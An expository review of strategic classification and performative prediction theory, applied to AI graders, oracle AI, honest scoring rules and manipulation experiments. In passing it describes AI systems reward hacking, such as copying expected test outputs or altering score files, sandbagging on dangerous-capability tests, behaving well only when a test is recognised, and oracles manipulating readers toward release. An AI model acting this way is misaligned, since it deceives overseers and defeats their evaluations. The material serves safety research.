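So far, every change people make has been fake. But an applicant who expects an exam may study for it, and an institution that made its decisions impossible to influence would lose the chance to encourage studying. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines which kinds of effort a scoring rule can encourage when the evaluator sees only the results.

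In their example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study raises both scores by 2, while an hour of cheating raises only the test score, by 3, and an hour of copying raises only the homework score, by 3. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most per hour, and if only the homework counts, copying does. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 4 to the total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3. The teacher can therefore get the student to study even though studying isn't the quickest way to raise either score.

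This stops working if the tricks are too effective. If an hour of cheating or copying adds 5, the student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same two scores and have 12 minutes left over. Then no grading scheme that rewards higher scores will make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the scores will encourage the desired activity unless other activities can produce at least the same scores with less total effort. A weighted sum can encourage any activity that a more complicated scheme can, provided that higher scores never lower the grade.

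The teacher in this example knows how much each activity raises each score and which activity produces learning. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) show that this kind of knowledge is necessary to design a rule that encourages improvement rather than gaming. They define gaming as a change that affects the prediction but not the true label, and improvement as a change that affects both. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, applicants who contribute extra to impress the company don't become more skilled. The company's records could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

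The theorem shows that any procedure that can always find a rule that encourages improvement, or correctly report that none exists, can also be used to find the direction of cause and effect. Suppose we know that one of two variables, A and B, affects the other, but not which. Let B be the quality to improve, and set the costs so that people can change only A. If A affects B, the procedure will find a rule that leads people to improve B. If B affects A, changing A can't improve B, so the procedure will report that no such rule exists. Running the procedure once for each such pair reveals the direction of every causal link, which observational data alone generally can't do. The proof assumes that whenever A affects B, some change to A raises B on average.

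Despite this result, an institution can still create good incentives, because experiments can supply the missing causal knowledge. It can also use features that don't cause the outcome. An exam score doesn't cause knowledge, but if learning the material is the easiest way to raise the score, the exam still encourages learning. Miller, Milli and Hardt show that specifying the cost function assumed in the social burden theorem also requires causal knowledge, since an institution can't tell which changes should be difficult without knowing which ones make people more qualified.

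If people's responses make them more likely to succeed, the institution needn't raise its threshold as far. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, with a single score, the best threshold then lies between the one for people who never respond and the gaming-proof one, which is between 60 and 70 in the example. They assume that people who raise their score become as likely to succeed as those who had that score to begin with. This is a strong causal assumption, and it fails for people who raise their score with books they don't read.

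### People who don't respond perfectly

In the model, everyone knows the rule exactly and responds in the way that is best for them. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt argue that this assumption leads to poor predictions and poor rules.

At a threshold of 70, the model predicts that many people will score exactly 70 and nobody will score between 60 and 70. Real scores rarely look like this. American credit scores from 2003 show no visible jump at 620, although lenders commonly used that cutoff for their better loans. The model still leaves a gap below the threshold even if people have different costs or respond only approximately. Such jumps do occur when somebody knows the cutoff and controls the score precisely, as teachers did when they marked New York's school exit exams before a reform in 2012.

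The model's stable thresholds can also disappear when some applicants never fake anything. Suppose a tenth of the applicants at each score are honest, and retraining has raised the threshold to 65. The honest applicants between 60 and 64 are still at their real scores, but the fakers have all left that range. On the current data, lowering the threshold to 60 would admit those honest applicants and no additional unqualified ones. The institution lowers it, the fakers move down to 60, and retraining starts raising the threshold again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, with a single score, no stable threshold exists whenever some but not all people are non-strategic, however few there are. In their simulation, retraining caused wide swings in the threshold even when almost everyone behaved as the model assumes.

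A third criticism concerns the social burden. No one will spend more on raising their score than acceptance is worth to them, so no unqualified person in the example will reach 70, whatever they believe about the rule. Raising the threshold above 70 could therefore exclude only qualified people. If some people misjudge the threshold or don't bother to fake, even 70 excludes some qualified people, and a lower threshold may be more accurate. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove more generally that, among all populations whose members never overspend in this way and never do worse when the threshold falls, perfectly rational people lead to the highest optimal threshold and hence the greatest social burden.

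As a remedy, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose the noisy response model, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. Suppose the threshold is 70 and a person's real score is 62. If they think the threshold is 68, they fake 6 points and fail. If they think it is 73, they give up. Across a large population, these errors smooth out the crowd of scores at the threshold and the gap just below it. A locally stable threshold, roughly one that no small adjustment would improve, then exists even if some people never respond. The optimal threshold is also lower than it would be if people were perfectly rational. An institution still has to measure how large people's errors are and how much money or effort faking takes, but it can do this before deploying a classifier.

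### Audits and repeated tests

An institution that can only choose a rule has to ignore or discount any feature that is easy to fake, even a useful one. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits. If the chance of detecting a fake is p, and getting caught leaves a person worse off by Δ than acceptance would, audits reduce the expected payoff from faking by pΔ.

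In one of their examples, a rejected applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, overstate their income at a cost of 0.3 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, overstating assets costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant lies about them. If it detects 40%, the cost rises to 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. Detecting 20% of false asset claims and 15% of false income claims is enough to make the applicant switch to the credential, because either lie then costs as much as earning it.

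Audits could also remove the social burden in the threshold example. With Δ equal to 2 and a detection rate of one half, faking even one point would cost more than acceptance is worth. The institution could then return its threshold to 60, and no qualified person would have to fake.

Audits sometimes accuse honest people, so more auditing isn't always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that total welfare is highest when auditing is just strong enough to deter faking. Behaviour depends only on pΔ, the audit frequency times the penalty, so an institution can combine frequent checks with mild penalties or rare checks with severe ones. An institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and mild penalties. These results assume that people know the detection rates, and that the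 chance of getting caught depends on which features a person fakes but not on how much they fake them.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) show in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* that repeated tests can encourage honest effort without audits. Applicants in their model move up or down a ladder of increasingly difficult tests. Someone who cheats has to cheat again at the next test, whereas someone who studies keeps part of what they learned. If people keep a fraction γ of their skill between tests and value the next period at a fraction β of the present one, the long-run cost of honest effort is only 1 − βγ times its immediate cost. With both fractions at 0.9, this factor is 0.19, so the tests may be able to encourage honest effort that costs up to about five times as much as cheating. No sequence of thresholds works beyond that limit, and even within it people go back to cheating if the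 next step is too high.

### Limits on learning a rule

Even an institution that knows how hard it is to fake has to learn its rule from a finite number of examples. The standard measure of how hard a rule is to learn is the VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases to which the available rules can assign every possible combination of labels. If it is finite, the institution can find a nearly best rule with enough examples, but if it is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough in general.

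*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) proves that gaming can raise the VC dimension from 1, almost the lowest possible, to infinity. In its example, people sit at points on a line and can move a short distance. Each rule accepts only a few isolated points, and no two rules accept the same point, so the rules are easy to tell apart. But the accepted points of different rules can lie so close together that one person can reach points accepted by many rules. The points are arranged so that, after people move, the rules produce every combination of acceptances and rejections.

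These rules were designed to be strange. Filmus and colleagues also prove that learning remains possible if both the rules and the moves available to people can be described with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This result covers linear classifiers and many neural networks, although learning them may take a very large number of examples.

A more practical problem is that an institution may not know which moves people can make. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies an institution that judges people one after another and sees only their altered features. If the institution knows the possible moves, it can keep its excess mistakes over the best fixed rule from growing faster than they would without gaming. If it doesn't, an earlier result that the paper cites shows that the number of mistakes can grow in proportion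 to the number of candidate rules. For example, an institution choosing among 1,000 rules, one of them perfect, needs to make only about ten mistakes without gaming, but may make on the order of 1,000 when people can game the rules in unknown ways.

### AI systems that game their graders

Several works already treat the training and testing of AI systems as a game. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) links Goodhart's law to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. It describes a Stackelberg game in which language models search for errors in a preference model (a grader trained to imitate human judgements) so that people can correct the errors. Kim (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, proposes deciding where to audit AI development by using Stackelberg security games, which model how to protect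 many targets with limited resources. The closer comparison with strategic classification below is an inference from the theorems.

| Strategic classification | An AI system and its grader |
|---|---|
| Person | The AI system, or the training process that adjusts it |
| Features | The answers, code and other behaviour that the grader sees |
| True label | Whether the work is good, or the system is safe |
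| Published rule | The grader's standards, which the system may learn from repeated feedback |
| Value of acceptance | Higher reward in training, or deployment |
| Cost of faking | Extra computation, lost performance elsewhere, or the difficulty of finding a trick |

This comparison holds even if the rule is not published. Podimata (2025) notes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* that people seldom know the whole rule used to judge them. An AI system in training, however, gets a score for every attempt, so it can learn the grader's weaknesses without seeing a description of the grader. It may also control its output more precisely than people control their credit scores. The criticism that real people aren't perfectly rational may therefore apply less to a capable AI system than to a loan applicant.

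Kleinberg and Raghavan's result applies well to grading AI systems. Suppose a developer grades a coding agent by automated tests and by a reviewer's rating. Writing a working program raises both scores. Copying the expected outputs into the program raises only the test score, and adding impressive comments raises only the rating. Even if each trick is the quickest way to raise one score, the right weighting of the two scores can make honest work the best way to raise the total. If a single trick, such as altering the file that stores the scores, raises both faster than honest work does, no weighting will help.

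The causal result applies too. A developer may find that safe systems tend to give cautious answers and decide to reward caution. This makes a system safer only if caution contributes to safety rather than just accompanying it, and the developer may not be able to tell which is true from a record of past systems.

Audits would work similarly, because the expected penalty would make a trick less rewarding than honest work. But in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model the institution sets the detection rate, whereas training an AI system can change it. If developers penalize only the tricks they catch, they also reward the system for the tricks they miss, so the detection rate may fall as training continues.

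Tests of dangerous abilities can give a model a reason to fake a low score rather than a high one. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes models that deliberately do badly on such tests to avoid restrictions. Milli and colleagues assume that moving to a worse position takes no effort, and deliberately failing a test may likewise take a capable system almost none. If so, no change in the threshold can prevent gaming. Developers would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as a comparison of the system's results on tasks of equal difficulty.

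Strategic classification models a single decision based on a person's features, so it leaves out what an AI system does after it passes a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and then decides whether to deploy another. Suppose the AI gains 1 if it misbehaves after deployment and 0 otherwise, and the evaluator deploys it only if it behaves well in the test. An AI that can recognize the test will behave well during it and misbehave once deployed. An AI that can't tell the difference has to misbehave with the same probability d in both situations, so it passes the test and then misbehaves with probability d(1 − d), which is at most one quarter. If it has to pass nine such tests, that probability is at most about 4%. This protection works only if the AI can't recognize the tests, which no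 threshold can ensure.

The comparison is weakest on costs. An institution can often estimate what a tutor or a fake document costs, but there is no obvious way to estimate the cost of a language model's tricks, and a more capable model may need less effort for them. The gaming-proof threshold is sensitive to this estimate. If a faked point costs 0.05 and the institution assumes 0.1, it sets the threshold at 70 when it needs 80, and everyone with a real score of 50 or more gets in. The same people would get in if a faked point did cost 0.1 and the institution ignored gaming.

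Training also breaks the assumption that the institution faces an agent with fixed aims. A parent who buys unread books to satisfy a school's rule wants the same things afterwards, whereas rewarding an AI system changes the system. If the grader accepts a trick, training makes the system more likely to use it again, perhaps on other tasks. If the grader rewards good work, the system may become more capable. Training doesn't reliably find the best response either, because it can reinforce only behaviour that the system tries. A trick that theory predicts may take a long time to appear, then spread quickly once the system finds it. Honest work may therefore be the system's best strategy under a given grader at the start of training but no longer be so by the end.

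## Theorems on forecasters that influence what they forecast

In strategic classification, people respond to the rule that judges them. For a forecaster, that rule is the one that scores its forecasts. In the coin example, the forecaster got its best score by exaggerating its forecasts, which made the coins easier to predict.

### Oracle AI

An oracle AI can affect the world through people who read its answers and act on them, although it seems safer than a system that acts in the world itself. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the usual proposal, in which developers confine the oracle to a "box" with a single output channel. Even a perfect box doesn't prevent the oracle from influencing its readers. The paper's worst-case model assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping earns it the highest possible reward, and that at least one possible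 answer would eventually lead its users to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that maximizes reward gives that answer to any question.

An oracle can do harm even if it gains nothing by escaping. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies an oracle whose only aim is a high score for its forecasts, and finds that this aim alone can lead it to publish false ones. The problem remains open, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists it among the fundamental issues with oracles.

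### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a number of points that depends on its forecast and on what then happens. The rule is proper if the forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting the probabilities it believes, and strictly proper if every other report scores lower on average. One strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule. If the forecast gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n possible outcomes, and outcome i occurs, the score is

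2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% earns 0.58 on average, reporting 60% earns 0.56 and reporting 100% earns 0.40. With two outcomes, the average score equals one minus twice the average squared loss, as defined in the coin example, so the report with the highest average score also has the lowest average loss.

Let G(p) be the average score of an honest forecast of probability p. Under the quadratic rule, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.50 for an honest forecast of 50% and 0.98 for an honest forecast of 99%. Honest forecasters therefore score better on easier questions. G curves upwards for every strictly proper rule, so its highest value is at p = 0 or p = 1, where the outcome is certain. The logarithmic rule, which developers use in training large language models, is strictly proper.

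A forecaster that can influence events gains by making them more certain. A weather forecaster can't do this, because the weather doesn't respond to forecasts.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

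f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points because each is accurate once published. The scores in the table were calculated for this report from this formula, using the quadratic scoring rule.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
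| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100%. It is wrong by 5.4 percentage points, which lowers its score by only 0.006. But it makes the outcome much more certain than an honest forecast of 10% or 90% would, which raises its score by 0.078. The newspaper's system scores best by announcing that a run is certain and largely causing it, although it could have correctly announced a 10% chance.

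To find this forecast, the system has to predict correctly how readers will react and compare forecasts across the whole range. A system that started at 10% and moved only in small steps that each raised its score would stop at about 3%. That forecast is also false, since the actual chance is 8.2%, but it does far less damage.

### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be

The bank run is one of many such cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one accurate forecast in which some inaccurate forecast scores higher. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability one the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

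A small misstatement can improve the forecaster's expected score because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the effect on events grows in direct proportion to the error. Suppose the newspaper publishes 9% instead of 10%. The chance of a run falls by about 0.4 percentage points, which makes the outcome slightly more certain and improves the expected score by more than the error reduces it. Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, a fixed point between 0 and 1 can be the best forecast only if it is exactly 50% or if small changes in the forecast there don't affect the probability of the event.

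How large the error can get depends on the sensitivity ε, which here is the most that the actual probability can move per unit of change in the forecast. For two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the theorem says that the best-scoring forecast p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ ε|p − 0.5|

If ε is 0.2, the error is at most 10 percentage points. In the coin example, the sensitivity was 0.2 and the optimal forecast was 83.3%, which is 33.3 points above even odds. The limit for that forecast is 0.2 times 33.3, or 6.7 points, and the forecast was exactly that far above the true chance.

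A forecast can have a small error and still be far from a fixed point. When ε is below one, there is only one fixed point, and the distance from it to the best-scoring forecast is at most the error divided by (1 − ε). This bound becomes very loose as ε approaches one. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a response function whose only fixed point is 80%. A forecast of 0% makes the actual chance 2.4%, so it is nearly accurate, and under the quadratic rule it scores 0.95, compared with 0.68 for the fixed point. Someone who checked only the forecaster's accuracy would find little wrong, although it had moved the probability from 80% to 2.4%.

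A different scoring rule can shrink the error when there are only two outcomes. In general, the error is at most ε times the ratio of G's slope to its curvature. If G is the exponential e^(Kp), that ratio is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most ε/K. A designer who knows ε can therefore make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

However, the rule penalizes the same misstatement far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the designer will accept an error of one percentage point, so K is 50. The penalty is then about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI system trained this way might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially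 as the permitted error shrinks.

The repair also doesn't make the forecaster indifferent between fixed points. The newspaper's system would do best near 90% under an exponential rule that rises with the forecast chance of a run, and near 10% under the mirror image of that rule. The designer would have to know in advance which outcome is preferable.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For any rule, Oesterheld and colleagues find a set of forecasts that would all score the same if they were accurate. They then construct a case where moving the forecast along this set shifts the actual probabilities in a different direction, towards outcomes that are easier to predict, so the forecaster gains by giving an inaccurate forecast. When ε is small, the error that no rule can prevent is roughly proportional to ε.

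The researchers also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic rule, using 948 randomly generated linear response functions. The average distance between the forecast probabilities and the actual ones was 0.10. Half the errors were above 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common, but the random functions gave the forecaster a lot of influence: in most of them, changing the forecast could move the actual probabilities by 30 to 80% as much. A forecaster with few readers would have less influence and would report much more honestly.

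### Rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke had earlier proposed removing the influence instead of adjusting the scoring rule. After their counterfactual oracle gives an answer, there is a small probability that an automatic system hides it from everyone. If the answer is hidden, the system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off before people read the answer. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It maximizes its expected reward by predicting what will happen if the answer stays hidden.

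They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors could read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly in the cases where its forecast was hidden. It forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6, but once investors read this, the company earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The oracle therefore accurately predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, but the forecast can be quite wrong once people read it.

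A counterfactual oracle often gives users the kind of warning they need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-negating answers, which help them prevent what is forecast, and a counterfactual oracle would describe the accident that happens if nobody hears the warning. It also proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers. The original design depends on good checks of what happens when the answer is hidden. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even in those cases. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer disappears, because the first oracle might then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

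Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its users consider safe, such as the names of companies whose shares might rise. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade people to release it. The forecast can still influence events, since investors may buy the shares it names.

### Stop-gradients

Developers usually train a forecaster by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that improves its score fastest. When the forecast influences the outcome, that direction has two parts. For a forecast of two outcomes, the rate at which the average score changes with p is

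G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p)

where G′ and G″ are the slope and curvature of G, and f′ is the slope of f. The first term moves the forecast towards the actual probability. The second rewards the forecaster for moving the actual probability towards certainty. A stop-gradient removes the second term by treating f(p) as a fixed number while the training program calculates the adjustment.

Repeated gradient descent, the version of retraining that takes one small step each round, has this effect because each step improves the score on the probabilities that the last forecast produced, without counting how the adjustment will change them. Since G″ is positive under the quadratic rule, the remaining term is zero only where f(p) = p, so training can stop only at a fixed point. A forecast at a fixed point is performatively stable, in the terms of the retraining theorems. Oesterheld and colleagues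 prove that training converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough and the forecast's influence there is weak enough.

Oesterheld and colleagues also connect accuracy with regret. Farina and Perdomo measured regret against the best single forecast, so their learner could have low regret without being accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter comparison, with an expert who knows the actual probability that each forecast produces. Under this comparison, and some technical conditions, average regret goes to zero exactly when average error does. In the road example, no learner could make either go to zero.

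Ordinary training on recorded outcomes already includes a stop-gradient, because the forecaster can't change the past. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Treutlein and Hudson explain how other methods put the missing term back. Some kinds of reinforcement learning try out forecasts and make the ones that scored well more likely. These methods reward a forecast for its effects as well as its accuracy, even if nobody has written those effects into the program.

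A search over hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, can do the same. Suppose a developer tries two versions of the newspaper's system on live readers. The version with a stop-gradient settles at 10% and scores 0.82 on average, while the version without one settles at 100% and scores 0.892. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version has selected the one that causes bank runs. Training experiments had already explored this loophole. Competition between companies could have a similar effect if customers choose the forecaster with the best record.

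Training can also produce a system that itself searches for high-scoring forecasts. If such a system has learned only from historical records, its training didn't determine whether it should count its own influence. The stop-gradient results describe what training rewards, so they can't guarantee what the system will do in situations its training never covered.

Even when training works as intended, it may reach a bad fixed point. In the bank-run example, a forecaster that starts at 59% and adjusts towards the actual probability ends at 10%, and one that starts at 61% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are perfectly accurate, but in the second case the bank has a 90% chance of failing because of where the forecaster happened to start. Treutlein and Hudson consider such a forecaster safer than one that chooses among fixed points for its own advantage. They think the safest oracles would forecast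 only things they can't influence.

### Forecasters that compete

People who use a forecast to decide what to do could ask what would happen under each possible action, so that the forecast doesn't have to anticipate their reaction. But the forecaster can then influence which action they choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital where patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An honest forecast of 90% earns a better score than an honest forecast of 20%, because the outcome is more certain. A forecaster that maximizes its score will therefore claim that extra care raises the chance of death above 90%. The doctors then withhold the care, so nobody finds out that the claim was false.

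Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no solution with a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best and the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it doesn't favour any particular outcome. In their example, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's average score under the logarithmic rule is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, and the forecaster's average score rises to −0.56.

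Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best on those forecasts. Suppose one forecaster tells the lie above and the other is honest. The decision maker sees the honest forecast of 50% and takes the first action. The liar's net score is then -0.22, whereas honesty would have given it zero. If a forecaster instead exaggerates the benefits of a bad action, the decision maker takes that action, and an honest forecaster scores higher than the liar.

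Making the outcome more predictable doesn't help either forecaster, because it raises both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. He also proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring has the required property. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

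The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that they play an equilibrium. The decision maker also has to stick to the decision rule, even when the forecasters disagree and the rule requires ignoring half of what they report. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes may still be wrong, because there is no outcome to check them against. The list of actions must also be detailed, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecast may still affect what they order. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search a long list by repeatedly dividing it in half, so a thousand actions need only about ten comparisons.

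Another weakness of the scoring is that two forecasters that tell the same lie both score zero, just as they would if both were honest. A forecaster that cares only about its score has a reason to expose the other, because it could score higher by doing so. But two copies of a system that both value a particular outcome might prefer to keep lying.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, designed so that ordinary training rewarded the forecaster for influencing the decision maker's choice. Models given ordinary training became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Hudson also applied zero-sum scoring to models that had already learned to influence the choice, using two slightly different forecasts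 from the same model. This removed the behavior faster than training in which the forecasts had no effect on the choice. The simulation shows that the method can work when the forecasters have nearly the same information, which the theorem also assumes.

### The Scientist AI argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a complete system that separates forecasting from choosing. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that statements about the world are true, given a fixed dataset. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with general assumptions and updating them on all the evidence. Most texts in the dataset are recorded as claims that someone made, and the Predictor must work out separately whether the claims are true. This is meant to discourage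 it from imitating people.

Training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its forecasts. This rule is broader than a stop-gradient because it also bars developers from choosing between saved versions of the model by how well they performed in deployment, which closes the hyperparameter loophole. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new Predictor, but only as further evidence to explain.

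The design treats publishing a forecast as an intervention whose effects the Predictor can estimate like those of any other action. The newspaper would ask, "How likely is a run if we publish 60%?" and likewise for every other forecast. An accurate Predictor would report the whole function f and would gain nothing from any particular choice of forecast to publish. Each question has a single correct answer, even when several forecasts would come true if published, because it specifies what the newspaper publishes.

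Ordinary program code outside the Predictor then decides what to publish. It searches for forecasts that would remain accurate after publication and chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted chance of harm. In the bank-run example, it could find 10%, 60% and 90% and choose 10%. If no such forecast exists, it can publish the one that comes closest to remaining accurate. It can also publish nothing, and must do so when the Predictor estimates that publishing a forecast would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

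This moves the choice of fixed point from an accident of training to a decision that someone can inspect. The choice is only as good as the Predictor's estimates of harm, however, so Bengio and colleagues also have to argue that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that hides danger. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with these safeguards in place, would raise the odds of the specified harm above an acceptable limit. Their theorem says that, at every stage of training,

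probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. The proof is that no group's share can exceed C × R after training, so the average of the shares can't either.

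The result is useful only if both numbers are small, and the paper argues for this without proving it. It argues that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users only if the Predictor misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. The 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure would be far too low if a single mistaken belief, for instance that a certain style of conversation is harmless, caused all the errors.

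The argument for a small C is that training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. They could still become more common by accident, if whatever makes a Predictor easy to train also makes it dangerous. Neither C nor R can be computed in practice. Searching for dangerous Predictors could show that R is large, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

The theorem also measures danger using the ideal posterior, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues assume that the starting assumptions and the data are neutral, and that the safeguards would be adequate if the Predictor were perfect. The second assumption could fail if many individually acceptable forecasts add up to serious harm. The paper gives requirements for turning raw text into suitable data, but no finished method. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse,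 honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of any agent that people build around the Predictor.

When forecasts can influence events, the most important condition is that nothing selects a Predictor for its effects. Developers can enforce this within one training run, but it is harder to enforce across an industry, where a company may drop a model that served its customers badly and copy one that seemed to forecast well. If the copied model had a good record partly because its forecasts influenced events, companies would have selected it partly for its effects, even though every training run met the condition.

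## Experiments that train a system and watch for manipulation

In most of these experiments, researchers trained small systems in simulations where a system can raise its score by changing the users or the data. They have tested whether keeping the best-scoring of several systems can reward this kind of steering even when the training does not. They have also tried rewarding it more directly.

### Selection outside the training run

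Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked which learning methods exploit an opportunity to change their own data. They say an incentive to do so is present whenever the change would improve the score. They call the incentive revealed if the method would find it with unlimited training, and hidden if it would not.

In the simplest test, a predictor guesses two random numbers each round and is scored by squared loss. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the predictor guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the average loss in the current round and removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next.

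Ordinary gradient descent almost never produced this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several predictors side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. This is a kind of meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts the learning process. With large populations, the predictors often guessed above 0.5, although the loss was the same as before. The outer loop compared losses after earlier guesses had taken effect, so it tended to copy predictors whose guesses had made their task easier.

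In another test, an agent chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Agents trained with the standard method and no outer loop passed. Agents trained with population-based training often cooperated, especially when the populations were large and the outer loop compared them frequently.

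The agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every round, which a longer time horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suspect that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it collects the extra point and looks successful. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, made the same mistake without any outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. While the agent repeated one action, it received a reward of −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, although defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the same round.

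The proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. With context swapping, the results of both tests returned to nearly the levels seen in ordinary training, although agents in groups of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the outer loop compared them after every round.

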